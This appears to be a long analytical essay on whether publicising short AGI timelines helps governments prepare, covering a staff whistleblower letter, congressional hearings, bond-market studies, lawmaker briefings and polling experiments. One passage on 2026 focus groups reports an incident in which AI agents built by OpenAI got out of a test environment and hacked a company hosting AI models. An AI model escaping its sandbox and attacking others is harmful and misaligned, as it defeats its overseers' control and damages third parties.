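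The letter's signatories argued that the companies know a great deal that outsiders don't and, as The Decoder summarised it, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees could correct this, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower protections helped little, because they cover illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to stop punishing critics through their financial stake in the company. They also wanted employees to be free to take their concerns to the public until an adequate channel existed.

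SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) described the letter's signatories as drawn from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the only one who had worked at Anthropic had since moved to Google DeepMind. Five signatories still worked at a lab, and four of them, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The letter is therefore weak evidence about the industry as a whole, though the anonymous signatures are decent evidence that staff at OpenAI were afraid to speak.

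The letter gave a different explanation for why the public was uninformed. Karnofsky had chosen to hold back, but the signatories wanted to speak and their employers would not let them. Fear of a race is not an obvious reason to defend a contract that protects a company from criticism.

That September, one signatory, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, told Blumenthal's subcommittee that companies might build AGI in as little as three years, or by September 2027. Like OpenAI, he defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He gave three years as an early possibility, not a median estimate.

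Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the same hearing that the views of insiders and the public differed most on AGI. She said that people in public and policy debates tended to treat human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while the leading companies took it seriously as a goal. Many of their staff thought they might reach it in ten or twenty years, and some thought in one to three. She thus stated two premises of the argument, that labs act on the expectation of AGI and that most officials and citizens don't share it. Her testimony also shows that insiders disagreed about timing, which is easy to miss if one reads only another witness's estimate of three years.

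### Warnings without a plan

In March 2025, the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Klein accepted that an enormously powerful technology might arrive within two or three years, but he was frustrated that officials would describe perhaps the most transformative technology in history and then become vague when he asked what to do about it. By his account, the Biden administration had kept almost everything voluntary and had asked AI companies for little beyond safety data.

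Buchanan answered that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He thought it was consistent to expect the technology soon and still not have "the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. The administration had restricted exports of advanced chips, which he considered a good policy on almost any view of the future. It had also set up an AI Safety Institute so that its successors would not start from nothing.

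Buchanan's team had stuck to the kind of measures that Clark thought would help whenever AGI arrived. That may have been sensible, but it is a problem for the claim that officials will prepare once they know AGI may be near. These officials took short timelines seriously, yet they mostly laid groundwork for somebody else. A less charitable reading is that they never quite believed the forecast. Buchanan gave this account after his side had left office, too late for voters to use it to judge the administration at the polls.

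In May, Amodei made a more specific claim, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and might push unemployment as high as 20%. He said that most lawmakers were unaware this was about to happen, and that the companies building the technology had a duty to be honest about it. This is the democratic-preparedness argument with job losses in place of AGI. The change makes the warning easier to act on, because legislators already have programmes for people who lose their jobs and can ask whether those programmes would cope. The warning also makes the company's own product sound capable, and an employer who hears that AI will soon do the work of junior staff may decide to buy it.

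### Members of Congress take it up

In June 2025, the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the video in *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025). Clark, testifying for Anthropic, said it could be possible to build powerful AI, which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a data center", by late 2026 or early 2027.

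Several members already had their own concerns. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip that he said showed a rogue army of AIs. He said that companies should not release AI until "we know it's safe". He was drafting an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans. Mowshowitz agreed with the aim but pointed out that nobody knows how to ensure either alignment or obedience to the law. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, warned that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development. Seth Moulton wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii raised superintelligence but left no time for an answer.

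Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI in the history of Congress. Mowshowitz was also pleased, but observed that most of the talk was about beating China. Both descriptions seem fair. Ritchie Torres said that the first country to reach artificial superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, and asked Clark what he thought of comparing the effort to the Manhattan Project, as a congressional commission had promoted doing the year before. Torres reacted almost exactly as the friend in Karnofsky's story does on learning how powerful AI could be. Mark Beall, another witness, tried to correct for this focus on competition by distinguishing two races, the familiar contest for economic and military advantage and the race to superintelligence. He presented the second as humanity against time, since any country that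 built superintelligence might lose control of it.

By 2025, members of Congress were making the argument themselves. The change was less sudden than it looks, because Blumenthal had already told a hearing in 2023 that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. But in 2025, members of both parties raised loss of control and self-improving AI at a hearing called to discuss something else, and one of them was writing a bill with AGI in its name.

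Lab representatives were still not fully frank. When Representative Brown of Ohio asked how to keep automation from leaving workers behind, Clark talked about investment in the workforce without mentioning the forecast Amodei had given Axios a month before. Mowshowitz thought Clark had said many useful things but kept holding back at the important moments. He also acknowledged that Clark was in a bind, since alarming a committee so focused on China might speed up the race.

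Two days after the hearing was described as a sign of rapid change, it would have been too early to know what it had achieved, but the advice to campaigners changed at once. In *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, Abby Babby (2025) argued that policymakers already knew "AI is a big deal" and that the next question was what America should do about it. Klein had asked much the same question in March.

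### The case for courage

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thought people in the field were still far too timid with officials. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, a process he thought could start "in as little as three years".

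The anecdote only partly fits the preparedness argument, because the official didn't need to be informed and was more alarmed than the experts at the table were willing to sound. Holding back can still do harm, because an official who hears only mild concerns from specialists may conclude that his own fears are eccentric. Soares also thinks that mild talk makes listeners suspicious, since they wonder why people who really believed that everybody might die would propose a bill that mainly asks companies for annual safety reports.

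Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill over which Ball and Kokotajlo had disagreed, to be explicit about the danger of extinction. One drafter told him that the veto proved him wrong, because the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares noted that politicians such as Ted Cruz and Vance spoke of AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry, and concluded that they had never heard the real reason for it. He admitted that he and the drafter had each found support for what they already believed.

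Soares's newer evidence came from readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They had asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there wasn't time. This is encouraging because these were the circles Karnofsky worried about most, but seven people is a small sample, and praising a book about extinction does not commit anyone to a policy or a date. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would not do so in public. Soares could not share all the details of his dinners, so his case for candour, like Karnofsky's case for holding back, rests partly on information shared in confidence.

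Some readers thought Soares was recommending the wrong tone. One argued that when a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, listeners wonder whether he thinks they are idiots. Soares replied that nobody should feign certainty, and that people should plainly state what they believe the main problem is and let the listener disagree. His friend who had worked on SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements but still unsure about the bill, because plain speaking that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

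### A demand for public consent

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

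They made no forecast of their own and relied for timing on the companies' stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade. Like Lazar and Pascal, they could therefore leave open when, or whether, the companies would succeed. The two conditions are also separate, so the public could still refuse superintelligence even if scientists were satisfied that it was safe.

The signatories did not say how to measure public buy-in or which public they meant. An opinion poll, an Act of Congress and a treaty would let very different people decide, and a majority in one country might approve a system that endangers all the others. Unlike the open letter Hogarth signed in 2023, which called for labs to pause for six months, this one called for a prohibition with no end date. No frontier lab stopped work because of it.

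### Briefings in 2026

In 2026 warnings of this kind reached larger institutions. Hinton briefed members of Congress in private. On 23 September Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council, and the Associated Press reported their warning about the risk AI could pose. Three years earlier, Hogarth had suggested that governments summon the heads of the labs, as these two were, and question them.

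## Who knew and who did not

The argument for telling people about short timelines assumes that labs and their investors were acting on the expectation that AGI might be near, while most legislators, civil servants and citizens did not know of that expectation. There was a gap in knowledge, but it was not simply between business and government. Most investors seem to have been about as unconvinced as most members of Parliament, and a few senior politicians had heard early on that AGI might be near.

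### Labs and the investors close to them

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote AGI into a contract. OpenAI used to say on its website that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology that came before it. Taken literally, the terms meant that Microsoft had paid billions of dollars for access that would end when it became most valuable. In October 2025 the companies revised the terms. An independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

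Microsoft evidently thought that AGI before 2032, or at least an announcement of it, was worth bargaining over. That doesn't mean it thought AGI likely, because contracts can cover unlikely events, and Microsoft's negotiators may have worried mainly that OpenAI would declare AGI early to get out of the deal.

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck in which Anthropic told prospective investors that the companies that trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. A pitch deck is a sales document, and this one did not promise AGI by 2026. Still, people deciding whether to fund Anthropic had read that the competition among AI companies might be settled within three years.

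These documents support the claim that labs and their backers were acting on the expectation that very powerful AI would arrive soon. But they come from a handful of companies, and people who already believed in AGI were the most likely to invest in those companies. Economists have looked at government bonds to learn what investors in general believed.

### Why AGI should raise interest rates

The theory comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected either of two extreme outcomes. In one, AI that shares human values pushes world economic growth above 30% a year. In the other, AI that doesn't share them causes human extinction.

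If people expect the boom, they expect to be much richer in ten years, so an extra dollar then will matter less to them than an extra dollar now. They save less and borrow more, and with fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate. If people expect extinction, they also save less, because nobody can spend savings after that, and the real rate rises in this case too.

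In the simplest textbook model, the real rate is roughly

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If γ is 2, a common assumption, an extra percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the real rate, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk adds one.

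The effect can be very large. If we ignore impatience and extinction, and everyone is certain that consumption will grow by 2% next year, the one-year real interest rate is about 4%. If people instead see a 20% chance of 30% growth and an 80% chance of 2% growth, the rate is nearly 13%. This model leaves out the frictions of real economies, but real rates should still be much higher if bond investors take a boom of this kind seriously.

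Share prices are harder to interpret. A boom could raise company profits, but extinction would end them, and even in a boom, higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

Chow and colleagues also checked whether growth and real rates move together in practice, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and professional inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. Some of this evidence is only correlation, as they acknowledge, and none of it comes from an economy growing at anything like 30% a year.

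In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on bonds lasting 30 to 50 years were low. They reasoned that either markets were right that transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Under both explanations, the bond market as a whole was not pricing in short timelines in early 2023, though people with short timelines naturally prefer the second.

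Bond yields aren't conclusive evidence of what investors thought about AGI itself. An investor might expect AI to match skilled humans at cognitive work in 2030 and still expect modest growth, because factories and power stations take time to build and laws take time to pass. That investor would have no reason to demand a higher real interest rate.

### What yields did around model releases

Later studies looked at how yields change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds before and after 30 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version of the paper, the dates run from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed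 lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared their result with those from 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. Within 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce a pattern this strong about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds they tested. Within 30 days on either side, the figure is about 13%. The movement close to the releases is therefore fairly well supported, but whether it lasted is less certain.

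They then sorted the releases using a forecast on Metaculus. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. This suggests that bond investors were reacting to progress in AI and not to unrelated events in the same weeks.

Yields fell, but they should have risen if investors were coming to expect a boom or extinction. In a simple version of the textbook model, the average release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that would lower expected growth by about one and a half points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by nearly three, unless investors' views drifted back in between. It is hard to believe that faster-than-expected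 AI progress made investors so much gloomier about growth.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI may enrich people who own shares while the households that hold safe bonds expect to get little. The rich may save much of what they gain, which would push up demand for safe assets. Faster growth may also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. In each case yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

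According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That difference would fit an explanation based on who receives the gains, since an open model spreads them more widely. It fits less well with the idea that each new model simply makes investors think AGI is closer.

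Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this work. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog, shared the abstract of an earlier version and answered "No". By 2026 Andrews and Farboodi were saying that investors do seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. These answers differ less than they appear to, because investors apparently treat AI as important enough to affect the price of government debt, but the price movements don't show that they expect a boom or a catastrophe soon. The share price of Nvidia, whose chips most labs rely on, also didn't respond consistently to the releases.

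Some evidence points the other way. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from big technology companies' capital spending and from industry forecasts that someone expects very high growth, though with great uncertainty. But that spending reflects the beliefs of the executives who approve it, and a pension fund that buys 30-year bonds is not betting on very high growth.

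The premise that investors were already acting on short timelines therefore holds for the labs and their most direct funders, but is doubtful for the market as a whole. This weakens the claim that only the public was uninformed. It also means a convincing public warning would reach investors with a great deal of money who had not yet joined the race.

### Legislators and their staff

Akash Wasil, an AI policy advocate, met congressional staff 50 to 70 times in May and June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject. He found that Congress had few settled opinions on AI policy. Many staff wanted to learn, and many asked whether he had draft legislation. He thought his visits mainly got staff to think about AI more and give it higher priority.

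Before and during those weeks, Wasil asked other people in AI governance about their experience. The vast majority had never talked to congressional staff. He later added that those who did speak to officials had concentrated on the executive branch. One reader asked what people in AI governance did all day. Another replied that most of them did research, and that until recently the field had had very few things to ask governments for. If that is right, many specialists stayed away because they had little to propose, and fear of a race was not a major reason.

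Even Wasil usually did not emphasise superintelligence or loss of control, and included them in a longer list of threats. So a staffer who met one of the few people making these visits in 2023 might still not have heard that AGI could be a few years away. Wasil now thinks it is more important to explain the risks of sudden jumps in ability and of AI that automates AI research.

The fullest account of legislators' knowledge comes from the campaign group ControlAI. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, including members of both Houses and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she reports that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly knew it from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with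 a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian who had heard about the risks assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptable, because that was the board's job.

García Martínez (2026) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had given 140 first briefings by February 2026. One in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to back ControlAI's campaign, which says that AI poses a risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs had told the campaigners beforehand that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The campaign had more than 100 supporters by that month, about 6% of the members of the five chambers. Support came slowly until 40 or 50 had signed, after which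 members began introducing their colleagues.

García Martínez is an advocate, and these figures rest on her own judgment of how familiar each person was with AI, without a questionnaire that others could check. Everyone in her sample had agreed to a meeting, which could skew the result in either direction. She began by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI, so others may have known even less. But members who already understood AI had little reason to accept a 45-minute introduction to it.

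Being unfamiliar with AI is also different from being unaware of short timelines. The campaign statement doesn't mention a date, so someone could sign it while expecting AGI in 2060. The briefings are strong evidence that many legislators had never considered what advanced AI might do, but only indirect evidence of when they expected it.

### Counting members of Congress

Others have tried to measure awareness from politicians' public statements. In mid-2026 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, reported that 40 sitting members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. He counted roughly three on a stricter measure of engagement.

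The figure of 40 comes from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Its president of government affairs, Mark Beall, testified at the June 2025 hearing where several members raised the subject, so the group also tries to bring about the statements it counts. That isn't evidence that the count is wrong, but it is a reason to be careful about what qualifies as discussing AGI.

Segerie also says the number has been doubling about every five and a half months, a claim that needs even more care. If the number had started at five in early 2023 and grown at that rate, it would have passed 535, the entire membership of Congress, well before mid-2026. The rate can therefore only describe a shorter and more recent period.

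A cruder search in January 2026 produced a smaller number. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post, used one AI model to look up the public statements of every member of Congress and another to score how seriously each member took AGI, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. About 20 members scored highly. For 151, the search found no substantial quotation about AI. The writer checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but the scores are noisy, and a difference of 20 names between this list and the tracker could easily come from different definitions.

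Who is on the list matters as much as how many are. About a third of these members took AGI seriously almost entirely as a contest with China. Anyone who shares Karnofsky's fear would think these members had missed the danger, though they understood that AGI could bring power.

Many politicians had opinions about AI but said nothing about AGI. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a 2026 article, sorted 256 members by their attitudes. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were broadly positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats broadly critical. Their reasons mostly concerned jobs, electricity bills, children's safety and China. When the reporter told members how she had classified them, a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after their press staff sent anxious messages. Public statements therefore show what politicians are willing to let people think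 they believe. A commenter on the AI-run search who works in politics made a similar point and advised comparing members' words with their votes.

None of these methods involves asking legislators when they expect AGI. A member who privately expects it in 2029 and says nothing would appear in the data as uninformed. Soares's dinner companion, who thought AI might begin to improve itself within three years, could have been such a member.

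### Officials outside national legislatures

Segerie has a worse impression of international bodies than of Congress. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had never had a conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. His team also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on governing AI. Fewer than 1% explicitly discussed extinction or a similar catastrophe, and about 7% raised something like loss of control, even though people who write to such a consultation are much more interested in AI than most officials. The search looked for exact phrases, so it would have missed some indirect references.

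### What citizens expect

Pollsters have asked people far more often whether AI worries them than when they expect AGI. One exception is a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, which asked a representative sample of US adults when AI would become sentient. The median answer was five years. Sentience is different from AGI, and respondents may have given a round number without having thought about the question before. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that the public thinks advanced AI is far off.

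Concern has been rising too. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans who thought AI would harm society went from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, when 43% also said they were concerned about AI causing human extinction. In Britain, 87% of respondents to a YouGov poll wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, though the campaign group ControlAI paid for the question and few people would say no to it.

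Hardly anybody brings up AI unless pollsters mention it first. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, about 1% named AI. Most citizens probably don't need to be told that AI could be powerful and frightening, but they may not know that the companies building it expect to reach AGI within a few years and are spending accordingly, or that the public could influence some decisions about it.

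### Did silence cause the ignorance?

Even if most officials were uninformed, forecasters' reticence may not have been the cause. Several other things could have kept officials uninformed no matter how much forecasters talked.

Chow and colleagues list several forecasts that were public by 2023, including an influential report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median for transformative AI was 2050 when she wrote it in 2020 and 2040 when she updated it in 2022. In two large surveys of AI researchers, the median was around 2060. OpenAI and Google DeepMind openly said they were trying to build AGI. This is weaker evidence against the reticence explanation than it seems, because an official who read all of it in 2022 could reasonably have concluded that AGI was a problem for the 2040s. Shorter timelines were also public, but mostly in blog posts and forum threads that few officials would have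 come across.

People like Karnofsky had put their views in print, so their reticence could have kept officials uninformed only if officials weren't going to look for those views themselves. Most had no time to look. García Martínez found that MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. Small staffs partly support the reticence explanation, though they are often treated as a rival to it. An office that can't do its own research learns only what somebody brings to it, and for years companies and their lobbyists were much more likely to approach officials than people worried about AGI were.

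Some people did approach lawmakers but failed to persuade them. The 2024 POLITICO report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described the doubts of Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chaired the House task force on AI. He granted that fear of the most advanced models might be justified, but he would not legislate without knowing what harm a law was meant to prevent. His Republican counterpart, Jay Obernolte, said after months of conversations with IBM and its allies that more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced AI was dangerous. Neither man lacked information. By January 2026 the AI-run search listed Lieu among the members who took both AGI and its dangers seriously, but it doesn't show what changed his mind.

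Many experts would say that doubt was the right response. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of the technology industry, argues that companies present AGI as the obvious next step with little proof beyond speculation. A legislator who accepts that argument knows about the forecast and has rejected it. Segerie met similar doubt after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, when officials asked him whether it wasn't "just hype". He conceded that the company was good at marketing before saying that the underlying trend was real.

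Outside the United States, people may distrust any talk of AGI. After an AI summit in Delhi, Dean Ball reported that people in global policy circles found talk of very powerful AI slightly discrediting because they saw "AGI" as an American imperial idea. If that is why officials ignore the forecast, more warnings from San Francisco could make things worse. But Ball did change some minds in Delhi with a report, so the distrust was not complete.

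Some people who believed in the danger did keep quiet, and some still do. Segerie says that nearly all the think tanks whose staff talk freely to him about extinction are vaguer about it in public. In one case, about ten organisations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the draft did not name a single specific risk, in case an official who disagreed with one stopped reading. CeSIA spent two weeks trying to change it and then submitted its own. Segerie also admits that he took the page about risks off CeSIA's website to make it look more institutional, which he now regrets. The motive in these cases was a wish to seem respectable rather than fear of a race, but it leaves officials equally uninformed.

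Some legislators responded quickly, which also suggests that nobody had told them before, since people who have already considered and dismissed a forecast don't usually react that way. A third of the parliamentarians whom García Martínez met took a public position they had been expected to find embarrassing. At the June 2025 hearing in Congress, Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

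The timing in the United States suggests that silence about AI was not the main cause of Congress's inattention, at least after 2023. That year Nancy Pelosi, who had just stepped down as the Democrats' leader in the House, told a new colleague that AI was the most important issue Congress would face, according to NOTUS. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* recalls that the Senate majority leader arranged three AI briefings for all senators and nine further forums. Bengio and Amodei also testified in public. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* reports that in November 2024 the bipartisan commission behind the Manhattan Project proposal explicitly recommended funding AI at least as capable as humans. Yet by Raw Story's account AI then got little attention on Capitol Hill until Mythos, and in January 2026 the AI-run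 search found only about 20 members who took AGI seriously.

Events seem to have alarmed lawmakers in a way that briefings had not. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min) describes a closed gathering in April 2026 where the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked a panel of experts whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". By September, members of both parties were floating proposals because they feared that developers would lose control of their models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) traces this concern to that summer's cyber incidents. But campaigners had also become louder by then, and perhaps the incidents alarmed members partly because somebody had already explained to them what to look for. García Martínez partly credits deepfakes and the visible pace of AI for her own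 results.

Reticence probably explains a fair amount of what officials did not know before 2023, when few people visited them and forecasts that AGI was near were hard to find. It explains much less of what American legislators failed to take in afterwards. Even in the early period, many of the specialists who never spoke to a congressional office were writing papers and had no particular belief that they should stay silent.

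An organisation that already briefs legislators could find out more by asking, before each first meeting, whether the legislator has heard that leading labs expect AGI within ten years and, separately, how likely the legislator thinks that is. Someone who has never been told will answer no to the first question, while someone who thinks it is hype will answer yes and then give a low number. If the organisation chose at random which offices to visit first, and asked all of them the same questions six months later, it could see whether the visits made a lasting difference. A lasting change would suggest that the offices had mainly lacked someone to tell them. If the briefed offices' answers had returned to where they started, thin staffing and competing demands would look like the bigger obstacle. Sending an American executive to some offices and a local professor to others would show how much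 of the disbelief is distrust of the messenger.

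## Whether early warning leads to preparation

A warning that AGI may be near leads to preparation only if someone with the power to act hears it, believes it, ranks it above other business, has a concrete measure to propose, and gets that measure working before AGI arrives. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, a warning would lead to timely action only about 17% of the time. Nobody knows the real percentages, but with this many steps, a country may still be far from prepared after a campaigner has persuaded a minister.

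### Where warnings get lost

In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 78% of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49% of US adults expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The Institute campaigns for controls on advanced AI, and respondents may have had something weaker than AGI in mind, but the public doesn't seem to find the idea that AGI may be near absurd.

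Concern about AI rarely makes it a political priority, though. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI, widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action. Yet they observe that AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. Only 1% of Americans told Gallup that AI was the country's most important problem, so a politician who ignores it probably loses few votes.

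Officials often get closer to preparing than voters do, but then stop because they have no specific proposal to adopt. The congressional staff whom Wasil met in 2023 asked him for draft legislation, and few people in his field had any to give them. Buchanan and his colleagues in the Biden administration expected very powerful AI soon but left office without a plan for its arrival. Nobody has tracked what followed a large sample of warnings, so any ranking of the obstacles is a matter of judgment. On this evidence, the most common obstacle is AI's low priority among voters and the lack of a proposal among officials.

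### Experiments that gave people a date

The preparedness argument assumes that hearing how soon AGI may arrive makes people want to prepare. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested something close to this by randomly assigning 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each group saw a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group saw no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

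UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three groups given a date were somewhat more worried about unemployment than the group given none, but their policy views were no different. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the group told 2060 was significantly more worried about losing a job, perhaps because people found that date more believable than an imminent one.

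If the experiment's groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. A comparison between two groups that large would reliably detect a shift of around eight percentage points in support for a policy that half the public favours, but could easily miss a shift of three or four. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a small one. A participant might also accept that AI will replace nurses by 2030 and still oppose a universal basic income. The experiment concerned jobs, and nobody in it read that AI might escape human control.

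Zhang had found much the same in three experiments she ran before ChatGPT existed. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) quotes her conclusion that raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. Because the results were similar across studies, they are less likely to be due to chance.

Expert forecasts do change people's beliefs. Hiring Lab describes an experiment in the United States and Japan in which one group read that generative AI was expected to replace 14% of current jobs and another read 47%. Both groups revised their own estimates, and they were more likely to do so for forecasts further in the future. That fits Menon and Zhang's guess about the 2060 group. People may defer to experts about distant events but rely on their own observations about next year, which would make a short timeline the hardest forecast to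 convince them of. The poll in which half of Americans expected expert-level AI within two years suggests a different explanation, that an early date was no longer news to many of them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Dates may be a poor way to persuade people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Schiff and Schiff tested messages on US state legislators and found that stories about AI's social, ethical and economic effects were as persuasive as expert information (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

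*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports the most recent evidence, which comes from focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women that a research firm ran in July and August 2026. In the first round, participants heard that Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had all warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm left out the three executives and instead described the Hugging Face incident that July, in which AI agents built by OpenAI got out of a test environment and hacked a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that participants in the first round had treated as conjecture now seemed real.

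The comparison is suggestive at best, because focus groups are small and not random, and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood. But participants in the first round had already supported six specific policies, such as government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, popular support for modest safeguards doesn't depend on when people expect AGI, and a forecast would be useful only if it made politicians act sooner or helped justify stronger measures.

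### What governments set up, and why

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce is probably the best-known example of a government responding to a warning about AI. Ministers announced it in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to build Britain's own capability in the kind of model behind ChatGPT and to spread the use of such models. That original plan looks like a response to ChatGPT's fame, but the emphasis moved to safety after Hogarth took over in June, two months after his essay. He reported that the department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived, and he recruited others to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

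In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus claims that the British and American governments both set up their research centres largely on the premise that AGI was imminent. He has long criticised such forecasts, so he means this as a complaint, and he offers no evidence for it. He seems about half right about Britain. The money came before the safety mission, and the mission owed a good deal to people like Hogarth. But the analysis ministers published alongside Sunak's speech suggests that they acted because they could not rule out a disaster, rather than because they believed AGI was a few years away.

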